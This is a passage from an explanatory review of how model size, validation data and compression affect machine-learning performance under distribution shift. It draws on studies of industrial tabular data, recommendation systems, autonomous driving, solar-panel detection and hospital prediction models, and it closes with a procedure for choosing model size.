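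Better models tend to do better on every test set, which would make the test sets look more consistent than they are. The researchers therefore predicted each OOD score from the ID score at the same point in training and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores, much as in the calculation of effective robustness. They then measured whether these differences rose and fell together across pairs of test sets.

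They found no consistent pattern. Scores on two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. The largest OPT model, trained on one of the datasets, scored 86.0% on a closely related dataset but 49.7%, no better than guessing, on a set of sentence pairs that share many words. The study covers only older models and one task, but it still means that a stopping point or penalty that looks best on one shifted test set may not be best on another.

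The same problem arises when only the strength of the shift changes. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added noise of ten increasing strengths to handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean digits and digits with the weakest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 other methods. For three of these methods, the table gives results for the ResNet-50 networks that did best at noise level 4. Spectral decoupling penalises large output scores, and VREx penalises differences in loss between training domains.

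| Training method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| VREx | 64.6% | 32.1% | 17.4% |

Ordinary training and spectral decoupling perform almost the same at noise level 4, but differ by more than 20 points at level 6. The researchers found that a network from ordinary training relied on small local details of the digits, which are useful until the noise hides them. Testing at several noise levels, including some beyond the expected range, would reveal this gap before deployment.

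The ranking of methods also changed with network size. With a small network of about 370,000 parameters, VREx scored 90.1% at level 4 and ordinary training 77.8%, whereas ordinary training scored higher than VREx with ResNet-50. A developer who picks a regulariser using a small model therefore needs to test it again at the size they will deploy.

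## How large should a deployed model be?

In theory, the best model size depends on the shift, because extra parameters can lower OOD error under some shifts and raise it under others. Since 2025, several groups have measured how size affects performance on the kinds of data that companies and hospitals use.

### Networks for industrial tables

Much of this data comes in tables, with a row for each case, such as a flight, and a column for each feature. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, assembled eight such datasets and trained models on 10,000 to about ten million rows of each. The tasks include predicting whether a flight will leave more than 15 minutes late, how long an order will take to cook, and which bank transactions are fraudulent.

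The shifts are natural. In seven datasets, the models train on past data and are tested on data from a later period. For example, the flight model trains on data from 2016 to 2022 and is tested on data from 2024. The eighth dataset is about web search, and its test queries come from a part of the collection with a different distribution. For comparison, the researchers also set aside rows from the training distribution as an in-distribution (ID) test set.

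They trained plain networks with three hidden blocks at 11 widths, from about 10,000 to 10 million parameters. At each width, they tried 100 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty. Repeating this for 87 combinations of dataset and training-set size gave 95,700 networks. For every width, they picked the learning rate, weight penalty and stopping point that did best on validation data, using shifted data for the out-of-distribution (OOD) results and in-distribution (ID) data for the ID results.

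On the ID tests, larger networks did better on almost all the datasets, and their advantage grew with the number of training rows. On the OOD tests, more training rows still helped, but more parameters gave little or no consistent gain. About 100,000 parameters were enough for the best OOD result on most datasets, which is one parameter per hundred rows when there are ten million training rows.

The larger networks were not clearly worse on the shifted data. Each was trained with the penalty and stopping point that worked best on the shifted validation data, which probably kept it from fitting patterns that did not last. A company that chose ten million parameters for these tasks would therefore gain little or nothing from having a hundred times the capacity.

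A likely reason is that a larger network can learn details of the training period that help only on other rows from that period. Marty and colleagues' small networks similarly learned the edge patterns of each environment once they had enough data. Rubachev and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They also found that a better training method can replace a lot of data. TabPack trains 64 networks with different settings together and combines the best ones. On the cooking times, one version reached an error of 0.4787 with 320,000 rows, while an ordinary network needed about 2.6 million rows to match it. For boosted trees, going from 10,000 rows to all nine million lowered the error by about 2.5%.

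### When the validation data come from the past

The easiest validation set to make is a random sample of past rows. To measure how much this hurts performance, Rubachev and colleagues tuned a network and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, twice on the same training rows. They chose the settings and the stopping point once with the shifted validation set and once with the ID set.

At smaller training sizes, the choice between ID and shifted validation data made little difference to OOD error. From about a million rows upward, networks tuned on ID data kept improving on ID tests while their OOD error rose on several datasets, most clearly those for weather, flight delays and cooking times. Boosted trees were less affected, and their OOD error mostly fell more slowly or rose slightly. With shifted validation data, OOD error generally kept falling or levelled off for both kinds of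 model.

Sanyal and colleagues had to corrupt half the labels to make ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions, but they did so here on industrial data without added noise. Because the threshold is about a million rows, a team that compares the two kinds of validation on a sample of 100,000 rows would probably find that they agree.

Tabular foundation models are networks pretrained on artificial tables. They take the training rows as part of their input and predict new rows without further training, so there is no step at which validation data could be used to choose anything. Practitioners usually add the validation rows to the input too.

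The researchers tested this on three datasets with harsher shifts. They kept only the latest 10% of the weather rows, from late spring, for a test in July; only flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic; and only the earliest quarter of the cooking orders. They then gave TabPFN v3.5, a recent foundation model, the training rows and 5,000 to 40,000 shifted validation rows.

The shifted validation rows helped a great deal when there were few training rows, and 40,000 helped more than 5,000. But OOD error began to rise with more training rows from the unrepresentative period. Dilution may explain this, since 5,000 shifted rows are a third of the input alongside 10,000 training rows but less than 1% alongside 640,000. A plain network that used the shifted rows only for tuning and stopping was generally more stable and even improved with more training rows. For tuning and stopping,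 5,000 shifted rows worked about as well as 40,000.

The larger versions of Kumo Tabular, a foundation model, did not consistently gain more from additional rows. The three sizes were trained on about 35, 71 and 137 million artificial tables. All of this evidence comes from eight datasets and fairly simple networks, so it does not support applying the figure of 100,000 parameters to images or text.

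### Search, recommendation and driving

Companies that run search and recommendation systems keep enlarging their models and report gains from doing so. In *On the Practice of Scaling Search Conversion Rate Prediction*, Pak, Jiang and colleagues (2026) predicted which product customers of the online shop Coupang would buy from a list of search results. They measured ranking quality on the seven days after the training period.

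More training data improved the ranking score by 0.47%, longer product embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each product) by 0.13%, and a larger network by 0.10%. All three together improved it by 0.74%, roughly the sum of the separate gains. Coupang then launched a model with 2.5 times the training data and eight times the computation per prediction. In online tests with customers, the share of searches that led to a purchase rose by 2.6%, and the larger network and embeddings accounted for 1.9 points of that increase.

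Where the parameters go matters as much as their number. In one network design, widening the feature-multiplying layers from about 500 to 4,000 units raised the gain over the baseline from 0.23% to 0.64%, but took about 12 times the computation. Widening the ordinary layers by the same factor produced no gain. *Exploring Scaling Laws of CTR Model for Online Performance Improvement* (2025) also cites findings that adding parameters alone is not enough to improve click prediction.

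Other companies report similar results. In *SORT* (2026), which describes an industrial ranking model, more data helped most, followed by longer customer histories and then a larger model. In *MTFM* (2026), which describes a recommender at Meituan, a Chinese shopping and delivery company, the performance gap between models of different sizes widened as the training data grew.

These results resemble Rubachev and colleagues' ID tests more than their shifted ones. The companies probably keep the shift small by updating their models often. Coupang trains a base model on about a year of data, fine-tunes it on the most recent 140 days, and retrains the base model periodically. In the flight task, by contrast, the training data ended a year before the test period began. If the benefit of a large model depends on frequent updates, a developer who cannot update should expect to gain less from using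 one.

For self-driving cars, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models with 0.9 to 118 million parameters on about 447,000 hours of human driving at Waymo. The models predict how everyone on the road will move. For each budget of computation $C$, the researchers looked for the combination of model size $N$ and number of training examples $D$ with the lowest validation loss, and found

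$$N\propto C^{0.63},\qquad D\propto C^{0.44}$$

Ten times the computation calls for about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suggest this is partly because a driving model needs more examples to cover uncommon situations.

They then let the models drive in a simulator, where a model's own actions determine what it sees next, so small mistakes can lead it into situations that are rare in the human logs. The number of failed scenarios, such as collisions or driving much further or less far than the human did, fell steadily as computation grew. This is good evidence that growing the model and the data together helps under a mild shift, but it does not separate the effect of size from that of data or show how a model would perform in an unfamiliar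 city.

The choice of extra data also matters. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that adding rare driving scenarios was more effective than adding randomly sampled ones.

### When labelled data are scarce

Most developers have far fewer examples than Waymo. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, trained five sizes of the object detector YOLO11 to find rooftop solar panels in drone photographs from Madagascar. They used 10% to 100% of the training images, three image resolutions and three random seeds, for a total of 180 runs. The table gives the average score over the amounts of data. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a detection counts as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half.

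| Parameters | 416 pixels | 640 pixels | 1,280 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 million | 0.409 | 0.433 | 0.444 |
| 9.5 million | 0.421 | 0.441 | 0.448 |
| 20.1 million | 0.419 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| 25.4 million | 0.399 | 0.413 | 0.410 |
| 57.0 million | 0.413 | 0.429 | 0.390 |

The paper's title overstates these results. The second-smallest detector did best at every resolution, and at 416 pixels the smallest did worse than three of the four larger ones. The largest detector fell clearly behind only at the highest resolution, where some of its runs did not fit in memory. Still, no detector above 9.5 million parameters performed well enough to justify its size, and higher resolution helped the small detectors more than extra parameters did.

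The experiment is mainly about scarce data, though the tests also involve some shift, because the researchers split the images by city so that no test city appears in training. But all the images come from one country and one collection campaign between July and September 2023. The researchers also didn't test on new images from the training cities, so we can't tell how much accuracy the detectors lost in new cities or whether the larger ones lost more.

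Two features of the design may have lowered the larger detectors' scores. All sizes were trained with the same learning rate, weight penalty and number of epochs, although a larger network may need different settings. The larger detectors were also still improving with more images. Using all of the images instead of half raised the smallest detector's score by 0.007 and the 25-million-parameter detector's by 0.025, so the ranking might change with a bigger dataset.

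Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi also argue that pretraining gave the larger detectors no advantage, because the pretrained detectors found almost no panels before fine-tuning. That test is not informative, because the detectors were pretrained on COCO, a set of everyday photographs with no category for solar panels. They could not have labelled a panel even if their features were useful.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 support the advice to look for more data before trying a larger model. In *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, Zhouluo (2026) trained several kinds of network on 5,000 to 50,000 images without explicit regularisation. More images consistently improved in-distribution test accuracy, while more complex models did not reliably improve it.

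A simpler experiment in the same paper shows why having little training data could do more harm under a shift. A polynomial of degree 100 had a test error of 20.64 when fitted to 50 noisy points and 0.09 when fitted to 150. The curve fitted to 50 points swung wildly near the right-hand edge of the training range and just beyond it. Shifted inputs often fall in such regions, where few training examples constrain a flexible model.

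### Models that move between hospitals

Hospitals often want to use models trained at other hospitals, so medicine offers some of the clearest tests of how model size affects performance under a real shift in the data. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) used records of about 25,000 intensive-care patients in Dresden and 94,000 in Boston. They trained models on 28 routine measurements, such as heart rate and blood oxygen, from one hospital and tested them on patients from the other, in both directions.

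They compared six models of increasing complexity. The simplest were logistic regression and a single decision tree. Two kinds of additive model, which learn a curve for each measurement and add the results, were in the middle. The most complex were boosted trees and a neural network.

The score is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect. The table shows the smallest and largest number of points that a model lost in the new hospital.

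| Prediction | Trained in | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | Dresden | 6.5 (logistic regression) | 11.5 (neural network) |
| Death in intensive care | Boston | 6.1 (logistic regression) | 10.2 (neural network) |
| Stay of a week or more | Dresden | 0.8 (logistic regression) | 8.9 (neural network) |
| Stay of a week or more | Boston | 15.0 (logistic regression) | 20.1 (boosted trees) |
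| Return within 72 hours | Dresden | 1.2 (decision tree) | 9.6 (neural network) |
| Return within 72 hours | Boston | 4.3 (logistic regression) | 9.2 (boosted trees) |

In the hospital that supplied the training data, boosted trees scored highest on some tasks and EBM, one of the additive models, on others, and the two were typically within a point of each other. After a move to a new hospital, the best model was always logistic regression or EBM, never the boosted trees or the neural network.

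A small drop in performance is not enough reason to choose a model, though. Logistic regression's score for predicting deaths dropped the least, but EBM scored higher in the new hospital in both directions.

Some of the loss occurs because the relation between oxygen setting and risk of death reverses between the hospitals. A low setting goes with a higher risk in the Boston data and a lower one in the Dresden data, probably because the Dresden records, unlike the Boston ones, list room air as 21% oxygen for patients who are not on a ventilator. Logistic regression, EBM and boosted trees all learned these opposite relations, so the reversal does not explain why the complex models lost more. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that complex models also exploit subtle patterns peculiar to one hospital.

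They tuned every model by cross-validation within the training hospital. Rubachev and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of tuning can make flexible models perform poorly on data unlike the training data. Stronger regularisation, chosen using data from a third hospital, might therefore have narrowed the gap.

*Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test* found the reverse with routine blood-clotting tests. It trained models on patients from eight hospitals and tested them on patients from two others, and boosted trees and random forests were the most competitive. But every model did better at the new hospitals than in ordinary cross-validation, which suggests that the shift did little harm. Training on eight hospitals may have kept the models from relying on the practices of a single hospital.

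A small model still performs poorly if it underfits. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Phonocardiogram Murmur Classification*, Kutlu and Çolak (2026) trained eleven classifiers to detect abnormal heart sounds in recordings of 753 patients from a children's dataset. The nine deep networks reached an AUROC of about 0.82 to 0.90 on held-out patients, largely regardless of their number of parameters, while the two classical models reached only 0.67 to 0.69.

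On a mixed collection of recordings, mostly from adults and made with various equipment, the best score was 0.738. No deep network both detected at least 80% of abnormal recordings and correctly identified at least 80% of normal ones. On a second, very uniform collection, most of the networks tended to give nearly every recording the same label, but the researchers' own design, which combines several representations of the sound, reached 0.985. The two collections differ in many ways besides uniformity, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. In this experiment, parameter count predicted little about the result.

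Many medical studies are too small to detect an effect of model size. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy of radiomics, deep learning, and hybrid AI* reviewed 22 studies of models that classify lung nodules. Only nine tested their models on outside data, and the median test set had about 90 nodules. With 90 nodules and an accuracy of 85%, the 95% margin of error is about ±7 percentage points.

### Does a compressed model lose robustness?

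Developers often shrink a model after training so that it fits on a phone or a car's computer. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. People then use a different model from the one the developers originally tested.

Early studies disagreed about how pruning affects robustness. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues found that pruned image classifiers kept almost the same overall accuracy but did much worse on a small set of unusual images and were more sensitive to corruptions. In 2021, Diffenderfer and colleagues found that some pruning methods produced networks at least as accurate as the originals on both clean and corrupted images.

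In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025) applied 15 combinations of pruning, quantisation and weight sharing to three image networks and tested the compressed networks on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On each dataset, 31 of the 45 compressed networks (69%) made no more errors on corrupted images than their uncompressed originals.

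The table compares their best and worst cases with the error on clean images. In each column, 100% means the same error as the original network.

| Network and dataset | Method | Error on clean images | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Pruning, weight sharing and quantisation | 61% | 77% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and quantisation | 57% | 78% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Quantisation | 309% | 202% |
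| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | Training that simulates quantisation | 79% | 88% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | Quantisation | 162% | 130% |

When compression improved accuracy on corrupted images, it improved accuracy on clean images by more, and when it damaged the network, both fell. Most of these methods also train the network further while compressing it, so the gains may come from the extra training rather than from removing weights. Compression that makes a network more accurate will usually also make it more robust to corruptions, but these figures provide no evidence that it makes networks more robust than their clean accuracy predicts.

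*Recti-Q* (2026), which studies vision systems for robots, reports that quantised networks can lose robustness even when they keep their clean accuracy. It proposes a repair that leaves the quantised network frozen, because the usual remedies need the full training data and compute-intensive retraining.

Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Dutta and colleagues found that quantising a language model switched 5% to 13.6% of its answers between right and wrong, although overall accuracy fell by less than two points. If 10% of answers switch and accuracy falls by two points, 6% went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. The same paper cites work by Hua and colleagues in which uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. A shift in the data tends to make more answers uncertain,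 so compression could change more answers on OOD data than on the developer's test set.

Pruning can also make a model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), pruning a network and then fine-tuning it reduced its accuracy under attack much faster than its ordinary accuracy.

### A procedure for choosing the size

The validation set should be chosen first, because it determines what the rest of the procedure can detect. It should imitate the expected shift, for example by covering the latest period or a whole hospital. In Rubachev and colleagues' harsher tests, 5,000 shifted rows were enough when used only to tune the network and decide when to stop training. A second held-out period or site then provides the final performance estimate. An in-distribution test set is still needed to tell whether a larger model is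 failing because of the shift.

The next step is to vary the size over at least a hundredfold range, for example by doubling or tripling it each time. Developers should retune the learning rate, the weight penalty and the stopping point at every size. A comparison under one fixed recipe, like the one on the solar panels, partly measures which size suits that recipe. This need not take long for tables. TabPack took between about one and three hours per dataset on one GPU to train and select its networks on the full training data.

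The sweep has to include the full training set, because the conflict between ID and OOD results in the industrial tables appeared only from about a million rows. Pak and colleagues recommend choosing the design on a smaller sample, because the ranking of their models stayed the same as they added data. This saved computation, but their test week directly followed the training period. The sweep also has to vary the age and variety of the training data, since adding rows from an unrepresentative period can raise OOD error.

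A larger model is worth considering if error on the shifted data keeps falling as the model grows, by more than it varies between random seeds. If that error levels off, the better choice is the smallest model whose error is within seed-to-seed variation of the lowest, even when in-distribution error is still falling. By this rule, the better choice on the solar panels is the detector with 2.6 million parameters at the highest resolution, because its score of 0.444 is too close to the best score of 0.448 to tell them apart.

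A smaller model is the safer choice when developers have only ID validation data, cannot update the model after deployment, have little local data, or have training data from only one site. Bohlen and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in Dresden, either on local patients alone or on the same patients plus 55,832 from Boston. Training on local patients alone worked better once there were about 500 of them for logistic regression, 1,250 for EBM and 4,250 for boosted trees. A hospital with 1,000 patients of its own would therefore do well to train a simple model on them alone, while one with no patient data would do better to use a simple model trained elsewhere than a complex one.

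These reasons are weaker when the training data cover many sites, when the model starts from good pretrained features, or when developers can update it every few weeks. In those cases, choosing too small a model is the more likely mistake, as the classical heart-sound models show.

Developers who plan to quantise or prune a model should do so before the final test. They should run the shifted tests on the compressed version and compare it with the original on individual answers as well as average scores. If compression greatly reduces a large model's OOD accuracy, a model trained at a smaller size from the start may work better, and the size sweep will already have produced candidates.
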